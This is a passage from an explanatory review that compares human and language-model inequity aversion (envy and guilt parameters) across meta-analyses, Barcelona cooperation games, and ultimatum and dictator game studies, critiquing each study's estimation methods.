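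Bruhin and colleagues write α with the opposite sign, so a negative number means a dislike of being behind. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) converts the values to the usual form, and the table uses its α values and shares. The β values follow from what each type, when ahead, would pay to give the other player a dollar, which was 86 cents for the strong altruists and 15 cents for the moderate ones.

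| Type | Share of students | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Averse to being behind | 12% | 0.44 | about 0 |

Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type and no type that disliked both being behind and being ahead. The students who disliked being behind come closest to envy in Fehr and Schmidt's sense. Bruhin and colleagues write that this type would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who is ahead. That figure looks like a slip, because an α of 0.44 in their utility function implies about 30 cents (0.437 divided by 1.437).

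The types also helped to predict what the same students did in ten trust games and two games of reward and punishment. Three types with four parameters each predicted 160 people's choices almost as well as separate estimates for every person, which took 640 parameters. These predictions were better than Blanco and colleagues', perhaps because each student made so many choices and the model allowed for reciprocity. However, the model implied that students who were averse to being behind would never repay another player's trust, and they did so when the cost was moderate.

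### Average α and β

Many papers take their human benchmark from Fehr and Schmidt, who assumed that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4, which gives an average of 0.85. For β they assumed values of 0, 0.25 and 0.6, with an average of 0.32. They chose these values to fit earlier ultimatum game results and did not measure them in individual people.

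Another common benchmark is the averages from Royal Holloway, 1.18 for α and 0.47 for β. Half of the α average comes from eight people who refused every offer below an equal split. Their refusals show only that their α was at least 4.5, and Blanco and colleagues entered 4.5 for each of them. Almost two-thirds of the participants had an α below 0.92. Nine people accepted every offer and were given an α of zero, although some of them may have been glad to see the other player do well, which would make their α negative.

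Nunnari and Pozzi combined 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average is 0.47 for α, the dislike of being behind (95 per cent interval 0.30 to 0.64), and 0.33 for β, the dislike of being ahead (0.27 to 0.40). An earlier version of the meta-analysis gave 0.43 for α and 0.29 for β, so either pair may appear in papers that cite it.

### Whether envy exceeds guilt

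These averages seem to give only weak support to the common claim that people mind being behind more than being ahead. The intervals overlap, and Nunnari and Pozzi say they cannot claim that α is statistically larger than β. In 83 of the 140 cases where a study estimated both, α was no larger than β, though these are estimates rather than people, and some articles contributed many of them. When Nunnari and Pozzi adjusted for the possibility that journals favour certain results, α fell to 0.34 and β rose to 0.40. They found no compelling evidence of such a bias, but the adjustment shows that a small correction can reverse the order.

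Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, found the reverse order, with people minding being ahead more than being behind. They had 73 American undergraduates choose between pairs of divisions in which each player got between 1 and 5 points. On average, α (aversion to being behind) was 0.02 and β (aversion to being ahead) was 0.26, and β was larger for 68 per cent of the students. The students received course credit but no money, and had eight seconds per choice. They might meet the same partner again, so some of their generosity may have been strategic. When predicting other people's choices, the students initially assumed that others would mind being behind more than being ahead.

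The α and β in this study differ somewhat from those in the Fehr-Schmidt formula because Stanley and colleagues gave separate weights to a player's own payoff (0.68 on average) and the other player's payoff (0.05), and added exponents that let large payoffs and gaps count more or less than proportionally. They suggest that earlier studies overstated envy partly because their formulas had no such term for altruism. But when every exponent equals 1, leaving out altruism would make an altruistic person seem less envious and more prone to guilt. In that case, a weight of w on the other's payoff has exactly the same effect as adding w to the weight on one's own payoff, lowering α by w and raising β by w.

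This also means that, without the exponents, the researchers could not tell from the choices whether α or β was larger in their function, because different weights on the two payoffs would fit equally well with the order reversed. The 68 per cent therefore depends on the exponents, and in simulations the researchers recovered two of the three poorly. Converting the averages to Fehr and Schmidt's formula is safer and, ignoring the exponents, gives an α of about −0.04 and a β of about 0.42. The order is still reversed, with β larger than α, and the result resembles the one from Zurich, where the averages across the three types were about −0.04 and 0.25.

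Both studies tested students, using choices in which the other player could not act. Nunnari and Pozzi's results suggest that the type of task matters a great deal. The table shows their averages by task and by region.

| Estimates included | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Games in which the other player also acts | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Choices by one person alone | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Northern Europe | 0.60 | 0.28 |
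| United States | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Southern Europe | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Envy (α) is more than three times guilt (β) when both players act, but smaller than guilt when one person decides alone. One reason is that people also refuse ultimatum offers out of a wish to punish. Nunnari and Pozzi also suggest that people in games where both players act see each other as opponents, which would strengthen envy and weaken guilt. A person who decides alone is fully responsible for any lead they end up with, and may worry about how it looks to others.

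The evidence on differences between groups of people is weaker. The order also reverses in Southern Europe, a group that includes Spain, but only six studies come from there. Nunnari and Pozzi compared regions without adjusting for the games used in each, so differences between games could explain part of the regional gap. They found no difference between students and other people, but most of the studies used students.

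Bruhin and colleagues suspect that students differ from other people. They cite a German panel of about 3,500 people in which roughly two-thirds disliked both being behind and being ahead, a combination that did not form a type among the Zurich students. They also cite a Dutch study in which young and highly educated people were less inequity-averse than others. That study's model did not allow for altruism, so its estimates of inequity aversion may include some altruism.

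### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a language model's answers imply an α of 0.5. The model seems to have little envy compared with the Royal Holloway average of 1.18, looks ordinary compared with the meta-analysis, and looks very envious compared with the average student in Zurich. A fair comparison therefore uses people who played the same games. If the 0.5 came from ultimatum refusals, the Royal Holloway players are a suitable group. The model falls near the middle of that group, since 31 per cent of the players had an α below 0.4 and 36 per cent had one of 0.92 or more. If the 0.5 came from dictator choices like those in Zurich, the model would resemble the 12 per cent of students who were averse to being behind.

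The human and model estimates also have to use the same method. The Royal Holloway method cannot produce an α below zero or above 4.5, while the Zurich method allows negative values. A model whose choices favor the other player would get an α of zero from the first method and a negative α from the second. Researchers also differ in whether they estimate α for each person and then average, or fit one α to everyone's choices together. In the estimates Nunnari and Pozzi collected, the unweighted mean α was 0.50 for the first approach and 0.24 for the second, though the studies also differed in other ways. Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 of their 72 participants for giving inconsistent answers, so a model's inconsistent runs would need the same treatment.

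The comparison should also include how much people vary around the average. Ten language models that all had the Zurich students' average α and β would match the students on average, but none of the models would pay to reduce the earnings of someone who was ahead of them, while about one in eight students would. Running a single model many times also produces a spread, but that spread corresponds to variation in one person's answers, not to differences between people.

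## Three open-weight models on the Barcelona games

In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had three open-weight models each play the 121 Barcelona games 20 times. The models, which anyone can download and run, were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, all small by the standards of 2026. Llama's cooperation rates came closest to those of the festival visitors, but only after the researchers reworked the instructions and began discarding answers with faulty reasoning.

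### From a prompt to a recorded choice

Each run was a fresh prompt about a single game. It described two players choosing at the same time between options A and B, listed the four outcomes and asked for a choice. The researchers randomly chose which letter stood for cooperation. They used no persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular person or type of person. They set the models to vary their answers from run to run. A model's cooperation rate for each game was the share of its 20 runs in which it cooperated. The 121 rates form a grid with one cell for each combination of S and T.

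The researchers tried four ways of getting an answer. In the first, "simple extraction", they asked for the letter alone, and Llama's choices looked almost random. In the second, "double extraction", the model wrote a long answer and Qwen then picked out the chosen letter. Llama cooperated more in Harmony Games with this method than with the first. The researchers chose Qwen for the second step after testing all three models on 100 long answers they had labelled by hand. Qwen got 97 per cent right, Llama 96 per cent and Mistral 83 per cent.

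The third method added a multi-step prompt in which the model had to group the four outcomes according to its own choice, compare the payoffs within each group and then decide. Two regions appeared in Llama's grid, with more cooperation where S was at least T and less where T was above R.

The fourth method added a "logical verifier". Before extracting the letter, Qwen classified each long answer as good or bad, using a list of criteria and six worked examples. An answer was bad if it contained wrong arithmetic, misdescribed an outcome, misunderstood the rules or ended in a choice that contradicted its own reasoning. After a bad answer, the model replayed the game until an answer passed. If a game kept producing bad answers and a new round brought no progress, the researchers switched the verifier off for that game. At most a quarter of the answers in any game skipped the check, and skipping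 was most common when S and T were both high.

Qwen's grid showed some pattern even with simple extraction and a clear one with double extraction, while Mistral's showed none until the multi-step prompt.

### How close the grids came

Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared the final grids in two ways. The correlation is high when two grids have high cooperation in the same games, even if their overall levels differ. The mean squared gap is the squared difference between the two cooperation rates, averaged over all games, so it also reflects differences in level.

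| Grid | Mean cooperation | Correlation with people | Squared gap from people | Correlation with equilibrium | Squared gap from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.031 | 0.77 | 0.089 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.091 | 0.60 | 0.182 |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.065 | 0.93 | 0.036 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.096 | | |

The human average was 0.48, so Llama cooperated less than people and the other two models cooperated more. Llama's grid was the closest to the human grid on both measures, and it was clearly closer to it than the Nash equilibrium was.

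Even so, a squared gap of 0.031 means that Llama's cooperation rate typically differed from the human rate by about 18 percentage points. Part of that is chance, because each cell contains only 20 model runs and about 69 human decisions. But if Llama and people had the same underlying rates, chance would produce an average squared gap of at most 0.016, so at least about half of the squared gap is a real difference.

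A much simpler rule than strategic reasoning would produce Qwen's correlation of 0.93 with the equilibrium. The equilibrium grid comes from a simulated population in which half the members cooperate at first and the higher-earning choice then spreads. In the Stag Hunt, the population ends up cooperating if S is above T − 5 and defecting if S is below it. In Snowdrift, the share of cooperators settles at (S − 5)/(S + T − 15), where both choices earn the same.

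A player who just adds up their own two possible payoffs for each option cooperates whenever S is above T − 5. If ties count as half, that rule has a correlation of 0.96 with the equilibrium grid. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen more game theory in training or may be better at logic, but it could have matched the equilibrium closely just by adding up its own payoffs.

Mistral cooperated more when T was no higher than R and less when T was above R. The researchers liken this to the optimists in the Barcelona games, who aim for the highest payoff they could get. Mistral's cooperation dropped at a similar point, but it cooperated in 72 per cent of the games, while a strict optimist would cooperate in only 45 per cent. To reach 72 per cent, Mistral must have cooperated in at least about 39 per cent of the games where T was above R, in which an optimist never cooperates.

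### Competitive play, removed by instruction

Cera Palatsi and colleagues first tried the original Barcelona instructions almost unchanged, then revised them to fix problems in the models' answers. They cut the background on the experiment because the models were replying conversationally instead of working through the payoffs. They stressed that there was only one round and that both players chose at the same time, because models had been cooperating to influence later rounds or the other player's current choice. They also replaced words such as "opponent" and "cooperate", which had led models to recite familiar game-theory scenarios.

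The change most relevant to envy was meant to stop the models from competing. In early trials, they often treated the games as contests and defected to beat the other player, even in Harmony Games, where defecting reduces both players' points. The researchers regarded this as a misunderstanding and added a statement that each player's prize depends only on their own points, followed by the sentence "The difference in points of both players has no effect on the prize."

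The statement is accurate, and would have been almost accurate in Barcelona too, where players earned lottery tickets for their own points. But the visitors were never told that the difference in points didn't matter, and their tutorial called the other player an "opponent". Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues treated defection in Harmony Games as a finding about people, characteristic of the "envious" group. Cera Palatsi and colleagues treated similar behaviour in models as an error to correct.

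They don't report how often each model played this way or what its grid looked like before they added the statement. It is also unclear whether the early behaviour reflected a competitive preference. A player who wants to maximise their lead cooperates when S is above T. But in one of the verifier's examples of bad reasoning, a player defects with S = 7 and T = 6, where a lone defector finishes a point behind. If the models often answered like this early on, they were linking defection with winning without comparing the two players' payoffs. Running the final procedure with and without the statement would show how much competitive play the statement removed, and in which games.

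Llama still cooperated more where S was at least T, even after being told that only its own points counted. This may be left-over competitiveness, but self-interest could also explain it, because whenever S is at least T in the Barcelona games, the worst payoff from cooperating is at least as high as the best payoff from defecting. With S = 8 and T = 6, for example, cooperating earns 10 or 8 points and defecting earns 6 or 5.

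With S = 6 and T = 8, cooperating is still better whatever the other player does, but to see this, the model has to compare 10 with 8 and 6 with 5. The multi-step prompt groups the payoffs by the model's own choice, so the numbers in each pair aren't side by side. A model that chose only by its own points, but sometimes made mistakes, would therefore cooperate most reliably in games where S is at least T.

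The researchers also replaced the lottery tickets with 10 euros a point, to make the link between points and money clear. Two points, which had been worth less than a cent in Barcelona, became 20 imaginary euros. The larger amounts may have affected the answers, since *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) links the scale of the payoffs to how much models cooperate.

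### Choosing prompts by how much the models cooperated

Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested several versions of the multi-step prompt and kept the one that produced the most cooperation from Llama and Mistral in games where S was at least T. They chose the verifier's instructions by the same standard. They reasoned that cooperation is the only sensible choice in these games, so defecting indicates faulty reasoning.

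That is a reasonable check on arithmetic, but S = T is also the line that defines the envious rule. The five group rules from Barcelona imply that people cooperated about 92 per cent of the time, on average, in the 21 games where S is at least T, so choosing prompts that raised cooperation in those games also moved the models towards the human results.

When choosing between prompts, the researchers didn't count the six Harmony Games where S is below T, although cooperation is equally correct in them. A prompt that corrected the models' mistakes only where S was at least T would therefore have scored as well as one that corrected them in every Harmony Game, even though only the first would create a boundary at S = T.

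The verifier can also change cooperation rates directly. For example, if a model cooperated in 60 per cent of its answers to a game, and the verifier passed 80 per cent of the cooperative answers but only 20 per cent of the others, the recorded cooperation rate would be 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the verifier could favour cooperative answers in games where cooperation is clearly correct, because answers that end in defection are more likely to contain a mistake.

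Cera Palatsi and colleagues compare the verifier to the attention checks that surveys use to screen out careless participants. But an attention check is usually a separate question, whereas the verifier is applied to the same answer that contains the choice. The Barcelona researchers did not remove people for poor reasoning, so the human grid includes the 12 per cent who seemed to choose at random. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested extraction against answers labelled by hand, but did not report doing the same for the verifier.

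The five group rules allow an estimate of how much these 21 games could contribute to the match. If everyone follows their group's rule and the groups are the sizes found in Barcelona, their choices form an artificial human grid. Its correlation with the Nash equilibrium is 0.75 and its squared gap is 0.095, close to the real data's 0.78 and 0.096, so it is a reasonable substitute.

A single player who cooperates only when S is at least T has a correlation of 0.88 with this artificial grid, almost the same as Llama's correlation with real people. The squared gap is large, at 0.13, because this player cooperates in only 17 per cent of games. If the player instead cooperates 92 per cent of the time when S is at least T and 37 per cent of the time otherwise, the correlation is still 0.88, but the squared gap falls to 0.012. One boundary is therefore enough to produce a correlation like Llama's,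 and the researchers used the same boundary to choose their prompts.

But their procedure can't explain the whole match. It rewarded cooperation where S was at least T but didn't discourage it elsewhere, so a prompt that made a model cooperate in every game would have scored perfectly. Mistral went through the same steps, and its answers even helped to select the prompt, yet its correlation with people was only 0.70. Llama had also begun to cooperate more in Harmony Games with double extraction, before the multi-step prompt and the verifier were added.

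The procedure most likely strengthened a pattern already present in Llama's answers. Cera Palatsi and colleagues report correlations only for the final method, so the size of this effect is unknown. Correlations for the earlier methods and the rejected prompts would help measure it. A better test would be to choose the prompt and verifier by their accuracy on hand-labelled reasoning, without looking at cooperation rates.

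### A matching average does not reveal the types behind it

Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared each model's average grid with the average of all the human players, though two very different populations can have the same average. They did not sort the models into behavioural phenotypes, the types that the Barcelona researchers found among people.

In the Harmony Game with S = 6 and T = 8, the five group rules together imply a cooperation rate of 64 per cent. A single player who cooperated at random 64 per cent of the time would have the same rate. More generally, a single player who picked one of the five rules at random before each game, with probabilities equal to the groups' relative sizes, would have the same average grid as the five groups.

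The difference appears only when the same player's choices in several games are linked. A player who follows the envious rule and defects in this Harmony Game will also defect in the Stag Hunt, while one who picks a new rule for each game might not.

Llama's answers can't be linked across games in this way, because each of the 20 runs per game was a separate prompt. Researchers could combine runs at random to make artificial players, but these would differ from one another only by chance, as in the randomised version of the Barcelona data.

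Llama's correlation of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that it is an "envious" player or that 30 per cent of its runs follow the envious rule. Llama did not follow that rule strictly, because even if it cooperated every time S was at least T, it must also have cooperated in about 28 per cent of its other runs to reach its overall average of 0.40.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose to study averages because they considered simulating individual people much harder. They also note that each model in effect acts as a single subject. They conclude that persona prompts aren't needed to reproduce the behaviour of a population. That conclusion holds at most for average cooperation rates, not for the differences between people.

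An earlier dictator-game study by John Horton found that one version of GPT-3 always chose the option with the highest total payoff when it was not told what to value. Matching the human choices required a mix of simulated players, with 52 per cent told to be selfish, 32 per cent to care about the total and 15 per cent to be inequity-averse.

To look for phenotypes, researchers could have a model play 15 or more games in one conversation, repeat this with many persona prompts or models, and then apply the clustering method used in Barcelona. With a single model and no personas, the clusters might only reflect how its first few answers influenced the later ones.

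### The new games and later models

Cera Palatsi and colleagues also had Llama play 320 games that the Barcelona visitors never saw. They kept R at 10 and P at 5 and varied S and T from 0 to 20. Llama again cooperated at high rates in most games where S was at least T. Where S was below T, it cooperated less when T was above R. When S and T were both below 5, its choices looked close to random.

The envious rule could explain the high cooperation in the new games wherever S is at least T, but so could selfishness when S and T are both above 10. In those games, S is the highest payoff a cooperator can get, and T is the highest a defector can get. With S = 15 and T = 12, a selfish player who goes for the highest possible payoff cooperates, and so does a player who wants to be ahead.

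The games with low payoffs are more informative. With S = 4 and T = 1, a player who wants to maximise their lead would still cooperate. Llama's near-random choices in this region are therefore evidence against a competitive preference, although the researchers suspect a numerical problem with payoffs close to zero.

The researchers publicly preregistered an experiment to test whether Llama or the Nash equilibrium better predicts what people do in the new games, for which no model could have memorised human results. By early December 2026, no results had appeared.

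Predicting people's choices better than the equilibrium does would be a fairly easy test for Llama, because the equilibrium predicts them poorly in the original games. Doing better than the five group rules would be harder. When Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues combined these rules in the right proportions, the result differed from the human grid by an average of 1.39 standard deviations, which they considered within normal statistical variation.

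The new games would also help clarify what the rules mean. As written, the optimist rule is to cooperate only if T is below R, so an optimist would defect when S = 15 and T = 12. But if optimists aim for the highest possible payoff, they would cooperate.

By that date, no published study had tested models released in 2026 on the Barcelona games either. Research on other games gives little reason to expect these models to choose as people do. The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. Mistral and Qwen fit that description, but Llama does not, because it cooperated less than people and its choices were closer to theirs than to the equilibrium. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models differ from one another mainly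 in cooperation.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either cooperated far more than people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or did not cooperate at all. The human range was 20 to 50 per cent.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen, along with three other open models, in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. None matched the human cooperation rate. When opponents changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the Barcelona visitors did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time. Llama, which had resembled people in the Barcelona games, did not do so here, though the comparison is imperfect because these games had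 repeated rounds and different prompts.

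## What models offer and refuse in the ultimatum game

Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game is the usual sign of envy, while a generous offer may come from guilt or from fear of refusal. Since 2024, several studies have had language models play as proposers, responders or both. Most of the models accept low offers that many people would refuse, and two studies conclude that models have less envy and more guilt than people. The evidence for low envy is fairly good for many models, but the guilt estimates come from a formula that gives stingier proposers a higher guilt score.

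### Estimates of high guilt and low envy

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, appear to have been the first to fit α and β to language models. They gave nine models pots of 2 to 10 dollars, allowed only whole-dollar offers, and collected 100 answers to each prompt. They also tested whether the models could follow the game by asking them to work out what each player would receive, and six of the nine passed.

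The researchers calculated α from the lowest offer that a model accepted more than half the time, and β by subtracting the average share the model offered from 1. The table shows the average offers and the resulting β values.

| Model | Average offer | β by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
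| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |

The most generous model gets the lowest guilt score (β), and a proposer who offered nothing would get a β of 1. The formula comes from Blanco and colleagues' modified dictator game, where a dictator who settles for a low equal payoff gives up a lot of money for equality. Ross and colleagues replaced that equal payoff with the ultimatum offer. A low offer therefore counts as strong guilt, even though the proposer tried to keep most of the money.

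The same formula explains why the models seem more prone to guilt than people. Ross and colleagues took their human figures from Fehr and Schmidt, whose assumed values for β average 0.32, and any average offer below 68 per cent gives a β above that. People mostly offer 40 to 50 per cent, which would give them a β of 0.5 to 0.6 by this formula, at least as high as most of the models' scores. These offers show only that the models gave about as much as people do, or somewhat more.

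The α estimates are sounder, and Ross and colleagues found them generally lower than the human values. Whole-dollar offers raise the estimates, because a model that accepts 1 dollar out of 10 gets an α of 0.125 even if it would have accepted a cent. With smaller increments, the models would have looked even less envious.

Llama 2 13B was the exception. It refused every offer, which made its α too large to plot. Envy can't explain refusing an even split, because neither player gets less than the other. The model probably wasn't using the payoffs to decide, even though it had passed the arithmetic check. As a proposer, it offered 56 per cent of the total on average.

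*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) used a similar design with Google's Gemma-7B. It reports an α of about 0.454 and a β of about 0.542, and describes this as a reversal of the usual human pattern, in which α is larger. The β seems to have the same problem as Ross and colleagues', because it equals 1 minus an offer of 45.8 per cent. With a male or female persona, Gemma offered an average of 46 to 48 per cent.

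The α of 0.454 is also hard to reconcile with their description of Gemma's play. They write that its acceptance threshold was close to 1 dollar, meaning that it accepted any positive offer. But a responder with an α of 0.454 would refuse any offer below 24 per cent of the pot, including 1 or 2 dollars out of 10.

The small pots are the likely cause. If the lowest accepted offer is 1 dollar, the threshold formula gives an α of 0.125 for a pot of 10 dollars, 0.5 for a pot of 4, and 1 for a pot of 3. For a pot of 2 dollars the formula is undefined, because 1 dollar is an even split. The average α over pots of 3 to 10 dollars is 0.34. Gemma may also have refused 1 dollar in some of the pots, which would raise the average further. With the gendered personas, its threshold was about 1.5 dollars.

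If Gemma did accept every positive offer, its acceptance of 1 dollar out of 10 is the most informative. It shows that α is at most 0.125, but α could equally be zero or negative. Offers of a few cents would have narrowed the range.

### How little newer models will accept

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, avoided this rounding problem by asking models for the lowest share they would accept. They tested six models with pots of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. They varied whether the other player was a person or an AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a person. They collected at least 50 answers for each combination and dropped incomplete or inconsistent ones.

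The table shows averages over all these conditions. The third column is the estimated change in a model's offer when the responder is a person instead of an AI, holding constant the size of the pot and whether the model plays for itself. The last column converts the lowest acceptable share into an α.

| Model | Average offer | Change for a human responder (points) | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
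|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | +7 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −24 | 12% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% | +27 | 16% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −2 | 10% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | +7 | 47% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | +13 | 36% | 1.3 |

Four of the six models have an α well below the 0.83 that Nunnari and Pozzi found for people in games where both players act. The other two are the smallest models in the study. Mistral mostly asked for half, so small changes in its answer would change its α a lot. Llama 3.2 also asked for at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, when it would accept very little. Its average of 36 per cent and the corresponding α of 1.3 therefore don't represent either kind of answer.

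Some models' thresholds also depend on the size of the pot, although the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts the same threshold when every payoff is multiplied by ten. With each tenfold increase, the lowest acceptable share fell by about 7 percentage points for the DeepSeek model and 6 for Gemma, rose by 3 for Llama 3.3, and stayed the same for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. People are also less likely to refuse when the stakes are very high, so DeepSeek and Gemma resemble people here, but a single α can't describe either model's thresholds.

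In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared four models with human data. They asked each model 100 times for the smallest part of a 100-dollar pot that it would accept. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B set lower thresholds than people, while DeepSeek-V3 did not. GPT-4o answered 1 dollar every time, which implies an α of at most about 0.01.

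In contrast, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, found almost no difference between models and people. They offered 17 open-weight models 8 euros out of 40, and the models accepted 80 per cent of the time. In an experiment with the same offer, 81 per cent of people accepted.

The match is less close than it looks. The models' average covers prompts that assigned five personalities, from cooperative to ruthless, so it does not describe what models do by default. It also combines very different models. Five accepted every time, whatever personality they were assigned, while a version of Llama 2 with its usual restrictions removed accepted only 20 per cent of the time. And accepting an offer of 20 per cent doesn't show the lowest offer a player would take. If most people would refuse anything below 19 per cent and most models would accept 1 per cent, most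 players in both groups would still accept 20.

This may also explain why Ferraz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree about how much personas affect responders. In the first study, the most selfish personality cut the share of even-split offers from 91 to 17 per cent, but acceptance rose from 69 to 92 per cent and then fell back to 75. In the second, personas changed responders' thresholds more often than any other choice, with significant shifts in about half of the comparisons. A shift in threshold from 1 dollar to 10 would count in Wang and colleagues' study, but would not show up in a test with one offer of 20 per cent, because the responder would accept that offer at either threshold. The studies also used different kinds of personas, with Wang and colleagues assigning characteristics such as age and occupation.

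The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5 mini, date from 2025. Ferraz and colleagues also ran a small check with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, using 200 answers per model in each role. These two models switched between all-or-nothing patterns even more sharply than the open models did, so their choices were no closer to people's.

### Generous offers and fear of refusal

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' answers into three modes. In "Spock Mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a proposer keeps nearly everything and a responder accepts almost any amount. In "Human Mode", proposers offer close to half and responders refuse low offers. In "Altruistic Mode", proposers give away considerably more than half. The same model can be in different modes in different conditions.

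The Fehr-Schmidt formula can't explain offers above half unless α is negative. Fear of refusal is also a poor reason for them, since an even split is already very unlikely to be refused, but the models often gave this reason. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep 1 dollar and offer 9 to an AI so that the person would be sure to get something.

Stated reasons are weak evidence of what determined a model's choice, as Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn. A model's explanation can follow the prompt even when its choices do not. Ferraz and colleagues found that, as the assigned personality became more selfish, responders' explanations mentioned fairness much less and personal gain much more, but their choices showed no such trend.

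Changing the opponent gives better evidence about why models make the offers they do. When the DeepSeek model played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from about 54 per cent of a 10-dollar pot to about 6 per cent of a 10,000-dollar pot. Against a person, it offered about half at every stake. These figures are estimates from a regression that closely fits the model's answers. Guilt about inequality would not fade as the pot grows, unless it applies only to people. Fear of refusal could explain the pattern if the model's answers reflect what is written about people, who often reject low offers, and about machines, which supposedly accept anything.

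GPT-5 mini, Mistral and Llama 3.2 also offered people more on average than they offered AIs. Gemma offered people less, mainly when it was advising a person, and Llama 3.3 showed no clear difference.

Llama 3.3 changed its offers most when the money belonged to someone else. Playing for itself with 10 dollars against an AI, it offered about 92 per cent, but when it advised a person, it recommended offering about 20 per cent. The risk of refusal and the inequality an offer would create are the same in both cases, but when the model advises, the person gives up the money. The model seems to give its own payoff very little weight, which is different from feeling guilty about having more than the other player.

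The dictator game is a more direct test because the recipient can't refuse. If a model offers half in both games, the risk of refusal isn't needed to explain its offers. If it offers more in the ultimatum game, the difference roughly measures the effect of that risk. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted the instructions from a high-stakes experiment in India, used pots of 20 to 200,000 rupees, and collected 150 answers for each condition.

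Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse, than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The difference was clearest in DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing as a dictator. In the ultimatum game it most often offered 1 rupee but frequently offered more. In its written reasoning, it considered how little it could offer without being refused, so its ultimatum offers are not a sign of guilt.

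The other five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators than as proposers. A model that failed to distinguish between the two games, as Polachek and colleagues conclude these did, would offer the same amount in both. Something in the ultimatum prompt must therefore have lowered their offers. The models may have offered less because the game's rules resemble textbook problems in which the correct answer is to offer as little as possible. Neither guilt nor fear of refusal can explain the lower offers, since a player with either motive should offer at least as much when the other player can refuse.

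These results leave one good example of a model with more guilt than envy. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o always gave $50 out of $100 as a dictator and always accepted $1 as a responder. Taken at face value, these choices imply a guilt parameter (β) of at least 0.5 and an envy parameter (α) close to zero. This supports Ross and colleagues' conclusion for one model, without relying on their formula.

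The even split could still be a default answer here. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 always contributed exactly half of its money to a public good and opened exactly half of the boxes in a gambling game, where aversion to inequality has no bearing on how many to open. Having GPT-4o choose between fixed pairs of payoffs, with no halfway number to pick, would show whether its generosity is more than a preference for the middle.

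### The money that proposers forgo

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the models lost through their offers. They assumed that a person refuses any offer below 25 per cent, and that an AI refuses any offer below the average threshold that the same model had set as a responder. The most a proposer can get from a person is then 75 per cent of the pot. A proposer who offers an even split gets 50 per cent, which is a third less than the maximum. If the proposer offers 20 per cent, the person refuses and the proposer gets nothing.

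By this measure, GPT-5 mini, playing for itself, lost 8 per cent against another AI but 60 per cent against a person. For Mistral the loss rose from 11 to 65 per cent, and for Llama 3.2 from 47 to 77 per cent. Llama 3.3 lost about 96 per cent against either opponent. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models miss out on a lot of money, especially when the responder is human, and suggest that training models to be helpful may be part of the reason.

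However, the measure combines opposite kinds of behaviour. Llama 3.3 lost money by giving nearly all of it away, while GPT-5 mini lost money against people by offering less than the assumed 25 per cent. A proposer who feels guilty about getting more than the other player will also give up money on purpose, so a loss doesn't show that a model played badly by its own standards.

The 25 per cent cut-off makes low offers look much more costly, and even splits somewhat more costly, than observed acceptance rates would. In the human data that Ferraz and colleagues used, 81 per cent of people accepted an offer of 20 per cent. A proposer who made that offer would earn about 65 per cent of the pot on average, so an even split, which earns 50 per cent, forgoes about 23 per cent of the possible payoff. Araujo and Uhlig's rule counts the 20 per cent offer as a total loss and the even split as forgoing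 a third.

### Why so few refusals

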